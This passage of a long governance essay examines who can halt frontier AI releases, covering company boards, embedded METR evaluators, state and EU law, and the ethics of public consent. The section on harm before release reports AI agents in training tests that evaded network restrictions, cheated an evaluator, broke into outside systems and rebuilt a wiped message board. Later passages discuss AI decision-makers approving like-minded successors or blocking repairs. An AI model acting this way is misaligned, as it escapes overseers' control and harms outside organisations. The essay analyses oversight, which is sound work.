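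Kaplan also thinks developers could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest how. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its measured perplexity on ordinary text would be terrible. They still think that a limit would do some good and that perplexity is harder to manipulate than a developer's written argument that its model is safe.

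Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would give a truer picture of the danger, but outsiders would have to be able to repeat them. OpenAI's figures come from a test on its own private code, and Kaplan's scores are internal to Anthropic.

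The table compares these measures with the conditions for a binding rule.

| Measure | Trigger | Who checks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause, 2023 | Tests of dangerous abilities, unclear by 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Training delay | A "higher standard" of alignment and security | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site | Anthropic |
| Pause in general releases | Better filters against misuse | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site | Anthropic |
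| 14-day wait | A fixed period, once Anthropic decides that a model advances the frontier | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site | Anthropic |
| Shared capability limits (proposed) | Perplexity and other measurements | Not settled | Not settled |

Checking has improved since 2023, but Anthropic can still end any of its own measures without an outsider's consent. It would lose some trust by abandoning measures it announced so publicly, though it survived dropping its promise to pause. It could bind itself further without waiting for a new law. For instance, it could agree not to start training in January until the outside evaluators confirm that it has met its own standard.

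## Who can stop a release at an AI company

Every AI company can lift the restrictions it places on itself, so their reliability depends on who can insist on them when the company would rather launch. At the large American developers, employees usually recommend whether to launch, executives decide, and a board or controlling owner can overrule the executives.

### OpenAI's chief executive and its safety committee

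At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. Its authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the conversion, under conditions set out in a memorandum that he and OpenAI signed. Those conditions let the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so it can act on doubts about a model without showing that the company misread a test.

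The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business and can appoint or remove all of its directors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

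There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release. This is weak evidence about whether it would, because a committee willing to stop one release in twenty would still let ten in a row go ahead 60% of the time.

The record of the people below the committee is easier to judge. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it to the New York Times in 2024. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 some of its expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update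 anyway because users in trials liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

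Altman has also used his authority to delay a release. In July 2025 he postponed a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone would be able to download. He wanted more safety tests, and pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the model the following month. His power to delay works, but it helps only when he has doubts himself.

### The board crisis of November 2023

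On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

A breakdown in trust led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, according to a review that the law firm WilmerHale completed for the new board in March 2024. People often describe the firing as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous technology, but the summary that OpenAI published says the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot check the summary against it.

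Despite this finding, the crisis is relevant to safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have judged a release well even if they had wanted to. A board needs sources of information other than the chief executive to make an informed decision to overrule him.

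The crisis also showed that the power to dismiss is hard to use. Employees and investors reversed the dismissal within a week, and the threat of dismissal is as hard to believe as the threat to withdraw a big bank's licence. The 2025 memorandum is an improvement because the committee can now hold back one model without dismissing anyone. Employees with shares could still put pressure on the committee, but they would have to revolt over a single launch date.

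### Anthropic's executives, its trust and its founders

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, two people decided on a release: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) finds that Anthropic's executives still made deployment decisions under the version in force this June.

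Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded the company and has a large stake in it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance such interests. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who appoint and can remove four of the seven directors. Since the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. The trustees cannot stop a release themselves and would have to rely on the directors they appointed either to tell Amodei to wait or to replace him. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the executives to defer to the board about a release.

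Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. The founders' majority protects a cautious chief executive from investors who want an earlier launch, but it also gives an incautious one powerful allies.

Anthropic has held models back several times. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT came out, partly because it feared starting a race. In 2026 it announced that its unreleased Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks, and in November it paused all general releases. The executives chose to wait in each case, and there is no publicly known case in which the board or the trust forced them to.

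### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in promising not to deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves. They then published frameworks explaining how they would do this.

Once a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case, which is a written argument that the model is safe enough. A corporate governance body has to find the argument adequate before general release, and the framework mentions several internal councils that could do so. All of them answer to Google's management, which answers to the directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

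In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google considered the release experimental. A company that launches in stages can always say the real launch has not happened yet, so a rule about releases should cover the first stage that exposes people outside the company to the technology.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, senior decision-makers judge how risky a model is, advised by researchers inside and outside the company. If they rate it high-risk, Meta will not release it until the company has reduced the danger. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds most of the shareholder votes, so nobody at Meta can overrule him. Meta has withheld at least one product, the speech generator Voicebox in 2023, because the company considered it too easy to misuse.

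Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Its 2025 framework makes designated staff responsible for particular risks, but the company launched Grok 4 in July that year and did not publish a safety assessment until August.

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It was one of 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to set up safety teams and test their models before release. It is also the only one of the six developers that needs a regulator's permission to launch a chatbot in its home country. Since August 2023, developers have had to register a chatbot with China's internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public, and in practice the regulator tests the chatbot first and can refuse. The review is mainly about content, especially political content, and does not prevent a company from publishing a model's weights for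 people abroad.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Safety staff | Chief executive and other senior executives | The board, most of whose members the trust appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Internal councils | Google's management and Alphabet's board |
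| Meta | Researchers and outside experts | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Executives under Elon Musk | Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek | Its own safety staff | Management under Liang Wenfeng | China's internet regulator, for services to the Chinese public |

No board or owner at any of the six companies is publicly known to have stopped a dangerous release that the executives wanted.

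Wang sees a good argument for leaving this power with developers, because they understand a model's dangers first and can act before it spreads. But he warns of "authority without consequence", because a developer does not bear most of the harm when a customer's system goes wrong. He would let developers restrict what a model can do and let each hospital or bank decide what the model does there. That is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it would not help with a danger to people who are not customers, since a hospital that refuses to use a model cannot prevent its release to everyone else.

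### Harm before any release

Even a perfect veto over releases would not have prevented the worst incidents of 2026, because they happened during internal training and testing. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. When the engineers wiped the message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

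These tests were not releases as the companies use the term, but they all exposed outsiders to risk, so someone needed the authority to stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that models go through before the company's own staff start using them. The review puts a decision at the right point, but the same executives are in charge of it.

### Evaluators inside the building

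METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved in and can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the company's conditions, including that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

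METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or cut their review, though it did neither.

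Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. This reassurance is worrying because it depends on the models being weak, and so stops applying when the developer builds a stronger one.

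The first assessments under the new terms came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A gatekeeper could have held back the next model until METR and Anthropic had settled the question, but METR could only publish its opinion, which it did 113 days after 15 July.

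The public also saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. Trusting six people instead of a company is an improvement, but readers are still far from being able to check the conclusions themselves.

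In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw.

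He is right about authority. METR is more independent than an ordinary auditor in one respect, because its money comes from donors and not from the companies. The social ties will be hard to avoid while so few people understand the subject. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. As for staff, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, or 5,000 for each embedded METR evaluator.

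There is also no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score may only show that training taught the model to pass the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An outsider with a veto would therefore have to rely on judgement, and most cases would depend on who had the burden of proof.

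Giving outsiders access to a company's systems is still useful when they have no authority to stop a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let government testers in Britain and the United States attack unreleased safeguards, and have used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Companies will usually accept this kind of advice because they can follow it without missing a launch date.

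METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies took part voluntarily.

### The White House accord and the planned standards authority

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

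Each company that signed the accord agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is then supposed to check the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

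Under the accord, the auditor can report a problem but cannot stop a release. The board committee comes closest to having that power, since a company might have to delay a launch to fix something, but the accord leaves that decision to the company. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The public can at least fairly ask each signatory who sits on its committee and what the committee has changed.

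Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order on it did not win enough support within the administration.

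The proposed AI body is based on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and brokers take this seriously because the law requires most of them to belong. A government agency also supervises FINRA. Nobody has yet said what powers the AI body would have. Without a similar law, a company it expelled could keep releasing models and might even save money.

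### What the law allows

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of a powerful AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, gives nobody the power to block a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when they launch a new model. They must also report serious incidents and send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

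SB 53 strengthens voluntary promises. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model in some circumstances, the company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise. But it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons, and the fine is too small to deter the company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $500 million by launching early. OpenAI's safety committee has real power to halt releases only because the attorney general also oversees charities, and OpenAI needed his cooperation to restructure one.

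New York followed a similar course. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill with a version of California's disclosure rules. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

Developers do not need the European Union's permission to launch a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also require a developer to reduce a danger if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the Union as a whole. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not publicly known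 to have ordered a withdrawal. This power is better suited to a chatbot, which the company can switch off, than to downloadable weights, which can no longer be recalled by the time anyone has evaluated them.

Regulators have also blocked AI products under laws written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023 because of how the company handled personal data. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both cases show that governments can act within days, but only after the public has been exposed to the product.

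US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, or pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore stop a company that refused the tests from deploying its system. The bill does not set how badly a model would have to perform before officials could block it, and leaves that to a later plan.

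Amodei favours a stronger law. Wang cites a June 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that the authorities should block or reverse a release when a model falls short of safety standards. In November he proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and control of the overall pace. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

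Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough, partly because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a launch had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most its full value, so it would put its own expected loss at $10 billion.

### A named decider, an outside stop and two clocks

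Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a release, and who is accountable for approving one? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

They would accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a power to stop a release that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested it. They do not want people to treat the number of stopped releases as a score, because the best sign of control is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop a release.

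The first of the three proposed measures is a record of each important decision, written before the company acts on it. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. After the launch, someone would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decider and anyone who had overridden a warning, but not the critics, so that a junior employee could object safely.

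The supervisor would also have the authority to stop a release, first by contract with the company and eventually by law. Similarly, stock exchanges automatically suspend trading when prices move past a preset limit, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

Under the third measure, each developer would publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a model every eight weeks and its evaluators need sixteen weeks for each. If they check one at a time, they will finish about three checks in a year while the company builds six models, and the backlog will keep growing. The company could pay for a second team or build more slowly, and outsiders could see whether it did either.

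For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication. A company can do that alone, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. They found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they studied began with one party adopting one rule. Publication would not have stopped any of the releases described above, as they accept, but it would have made it harder for executives to claim afterwards that nobody had warned them.

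A likely objection is that most records would name the chief executive, who would still be an advocate for release. He may take more care if he knows that people will read the warnings he rejected, but he may also become as wary of blame as some regulators are. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to ignore how a decision turned out, but after a catastrophe the public would probably judge the decision by its outcome.

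A company could easily manipulate the clocks by checking less, which would shorten its checking time, or by starting the building clock late. The two times it reported would mean little unless the supervisor defined what counts as a finished check. That raises Cotra's problem again, because nobody has agreed on the methods.

Giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a release would do the most good, but it is the hardest part to arrange. If the supervisor exists only by contract, the company can let the contract lapse, which is the weakness Gyges sees in METR. A partial answer may be a promise to a public official, like the one in OpenAI's memorandum, which the company cannot quietly withdraw. Each added veto blocks more good releases, so one competent supervisor would probably be enough, with a duty to give reasons and a deadline for reviewing each stop.

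### When AI agents make the decision

In all of these arrangements, a person decides. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect that to change. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. By "handoff" they mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents.

Agents already do most of the work. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Agents also do most of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in every million records.

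People still make the important go/no-go decisions, such as approving an expensive training run or a release. But people are slow, and the faster the agents become, the larger the share of a project's time these decisions take up. Suppose that decisions take up 10% of the time when people do all the work, and that agents then do the rest ten times faster. The project finishes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3, times faster. If agents made the decisions too, it would finish 10 times faster. With agents that work 100 times faster than people, the project speeds up 9.2 times if people keep making the decisions and 100 times if agents take them over. A company with rivals close behind will find it difficult to resist handing the decisions over. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

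Letting an AI decide would have some advantages. It owns no shares, and it could read every test result, which no chief executive does. Anthropic has already asked Claude for a second opinion on its risk assessment and included Claude's review in its August risk report.

But the developer trains the agent, and may pass on its mistakes and its wish to launch. The agent might also have aims that nobody intended, and could then approve a successor that shared them. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's normal models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave. An agent also cannot be held accountable for its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as belonging to a person with something to lose, and an agent loses nothing if it approves a disastrous launch.

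A company could reduce the danger by letting AI agents stop a release but not order one, although an agent might then block a repair that conflicted with its goals. People would still have to approve each release, and they would have to do more than sign a summary that another agent wrote.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government task force set standards for reporting how much reviewing and deciding each company has handed over. These reports would reveal a complete handoff, but probably not one where a person still signs off but no longer understands what they are approving. A direct test would be to send a deliberately misaligned model through the normal release process, without warning the approvers, and see whether any of them stops it.

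## The consent of the people exposed to the risk

In October 2026, Sam Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Someone could agree with how Altman weighs the risks and benefits and still object to his deciding for everyone else.

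Conflicts of interest and motivated reasoning can lead an advocate to misjudge whether to launch a technology. Someone wiser, with less to gain from the launch, would be less prone to this error but might have no more right to make the decision.

### A perfect decider whom nobody chose

Suppose an engineer finds that she alone can launch a superintelligence. She knows the exact risk on every possible date, and she has no financial stake in the launch and no public position to defend. Nobody appointed her or can remove her. If she picks the best date, tells no one, and the launch goes well, has she wronged anybody?

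The best launch date depends on whose lives count. In the main timing example, it was about nine years away for people alive today and 39 years away for someone who cared only about humanity's survival. Even if the engineer knew every fact, she would have to choose between these dates using her own values, and so would impose those values on everyone.

Even if she happens to share the values most people would reach after long discussion, she resembles a surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without asking. The surgeon may have the odds right, and may even choose the operation the patient would have chosen, but the patient was entitled to make the choice. In Bostrom's comparison of a launch to heart surgery, the patient is the one who decides.

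This complaint has limits, because most people would prefer the engineer if the only alternative were an elected assembly that would launch far too early and kill half of humanity. But no real decider is perfect, and people who cannot remove the engineer have no protection if they have misjudged her.

### The argument for consent

1. A launch exposes people to a risk of serious harm.
2. People have a right that others not expose them to such a risk without their agreement or some other good justification.
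3. Knowing a great deal and meaning well is not a sufficient justification.
4. Most of the people exposed have not agreed and had no say.
5. So an advocate who lacks both their agreement and a fair substitute for it has no right to launch.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives an example that supports the second and third premises. Gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. If the repairman volunteers, most of that objection disappears even though the probabilities are the same, so consent makes a moral difference that a count of expected deaths leaves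 out.

The fourth premise draws on the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision significantly affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the fact that people without a say are subject to forces they can barely control. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin) argues that territorial electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours, but that governments and companies now affect people far away, who should have a say too. Americans make up only about 4% of the people an American superintelligence could kill.

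The principle has a well-known difficulty. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the political theorist F. G. Whelan, who argued that democracy cannot decide by vote who may vote, because that vote would already need an electorate. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither this principle nor its main rival, which gives a say to the people a decision binds, fits every case. The dispute matters less for a launch that might kill everyone, because such a launch plainly affects everyone alive.

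### If everyone had a veto

Requiring everybody's actual consent would forbid almost everything. Hansson points out that any resident could stop everyone else from driving in her town, and her neighbours could stop her from heating her house with coal. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a worldwide launch, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

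The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem in 1974 with the obvious solution of ignoring risks below some threshold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, no certain harm is too small to count, so there is no principled minimum for the probability of harm either. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) instead considers whether the harm would be a normal result of the action. A careful driver kills a pedestrian only if something goes wrong that calls for an explanation, such as a brake failure. That may excuse driving, but it is less help to developers who don't yet know how their system normally behaves.

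In the encyclopedia, Hansson proposes that people's right not to face risks from others can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits them. For example, drivers endanger one another to a similar degree and gain a similar freedom.

A superintelligence launched today would fail this test. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger, but she poses no comparable risk to the developers, and nobody has guaranteed her any of the gains. They argue that she should receive a fair share if things go well. Nobody could compensate her if she died, so she would have to be paid for bearing the risk itself. A share of the benefits would help give her reason to accept the arrangement, but it would not amount to consent, since people may refuse a risk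 whatever they are offered.

### People nobody can ask

Future people have a great deal at stake, but nobody can ask for their consent. Arrhenius mentions in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies could represent them. A proxy would presumably care most about survival and favour the 39-year wait. It is hard to say how many votes the proxy should have. With one vote for each future person, it would outvote everyone alive. Giving it one seat in twelve would be arbitrary, though probably better than giving it none.

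Refusing a launch also harms people. A dying patient who would accept the danger for a chance of a cure can object that she never consented to the delay. The usual reply is that her disease would kill her, whereas a launch would create a new danger. That difference matters, but someone who withholds a finished medicine from a willing patient is actively blocking her treatment.

A person's consent is enough only if she alone bears the risk. She can accept an experimental drug for herself, but she can't accept a superintelligence without exposing her neighbours to it. If developers can confine a danger to volunteers, the volunteers' consent is an argument for launching. If they can't, one person's consent doesn't override another's refusal, and people need some joint way to decide.

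### Old and young, rich and poor

In Bostrom's analysis, an earlier launch is better for the old and the sick, who may not live to see a later one, and for the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose. A later launch is better for people who are young and comfortable.

The next table applies the earlier timing formula to three people. Today's risk is 50%, and safety work cuts it by about a tenth each year. The last three columns show each person's chance of living to see a successful launch, assuming for simplicity that their death rates stay constant.

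| Years left on average | Best date | Launch today | Launch in 4.1 years | Launch in 9.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Today | 50% | 44% | 32% |
| 40 | In 9.2 years | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| 60 | In 12.5 years | 50% | 62% | 69% |

If the three voted in their own interests, the 9.2-year date would beat each of the others by two votes to one. The oldest person would then be 18 points worse off than with a launch today. The 4.1-year date gives a slightly better average, because it helps the oldest more than it hurts the other two, but it would lose the vote. Majority voting ignores how much each person stands to lose. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises a similar problem, that if people get a say because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious that their say should be equal. But if votes were weighted by stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

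Many people also think that helping the worse off matters more. Bostrom finds that this usually favours an earlier launch, but the result depends on who counts as worse off. On a view he calls "full cup", people who reach about seventy have had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim and the best date moves much later. He rejects this view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how to weigh an 80-year-old's claim against a 20-year-old's.

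The argument about the poor also depends on the benefits reaching them. A villager with no clinic would face the danger on the day of the launch but might wait decades for the medicine, so would have less reason to want an early launch.

The choice of who sits on a deciding body therefore affects the launch date. The American president is 80 and the Chinese president is 73, so narrow self-interest would make both impatient. The founders of AI companies are mostly younger and live very comfortably, which should make them patient, though Bostrom notes that some people may want an earlier launch for profit, glory or influence. Few people reason so coldly about their own deaths, and an old leader may care most about his grandchildren. Still, a large enough body chosen by lot would have roughly the same mix of ages, incomes and illnesses as the public, though children would need someone to speak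 for them.

### The Cambridge review

In 1976 a group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed whether scientists could go ahead with recombinant DNA experiments, which many people feared. Harvard was planning a laboratory for these experiments at P3, the second-strictest of four containment levels. About a year earlier, scientists at the Asilomar conference had agreed on guidelines for such work. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Harvard advertised a public meeting in a newspaper's classified notices without mentioning recombinant DNA.

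A local weekly put the story on its cover in June, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often picked fights with Harvard, called hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments. It could do this because Massachusetts cities have broad powers over public health.

The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he chose its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because most had fixed views and some had a "self interest in experimentation". He chose residents instead, including a nun, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor. Cambridge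 Day reports that none had experience in biological research.

The board met twice a week for four months. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. The research had to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board unanimously recommended allowing it under the national guidelines, with extra precautions, and the council turned the recommendations into law in February 1977. The law banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the biologist George Wald praised the board even though he opposed the research, which is good evidence that the process was fair.

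The review held up the riskier experiments for about seven months. Biologists complained that the city then forbade work the national rules allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delays and did some of his gene cloning at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, so the local rules moved some of the risk elsewhere.

They did not drive the industry away, however. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities, partly because Cambridge had already debated and settled its rules, while nobody knew what the others would require. Scheffler argues that settled local rules helped the Boston area become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. Being close to Harvard and MIT must have helped too, since Biogen's scientific advisers considered it essential.

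The review had several advantages that a decision about superintelligence might lack. The council could stop the work while the residents deliberated, a few months' delay did little harm, and the board had a narrow question to answer, which left out what it called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. Its members spoke only for Cambridge, although the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world".

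### Asking the public about AI

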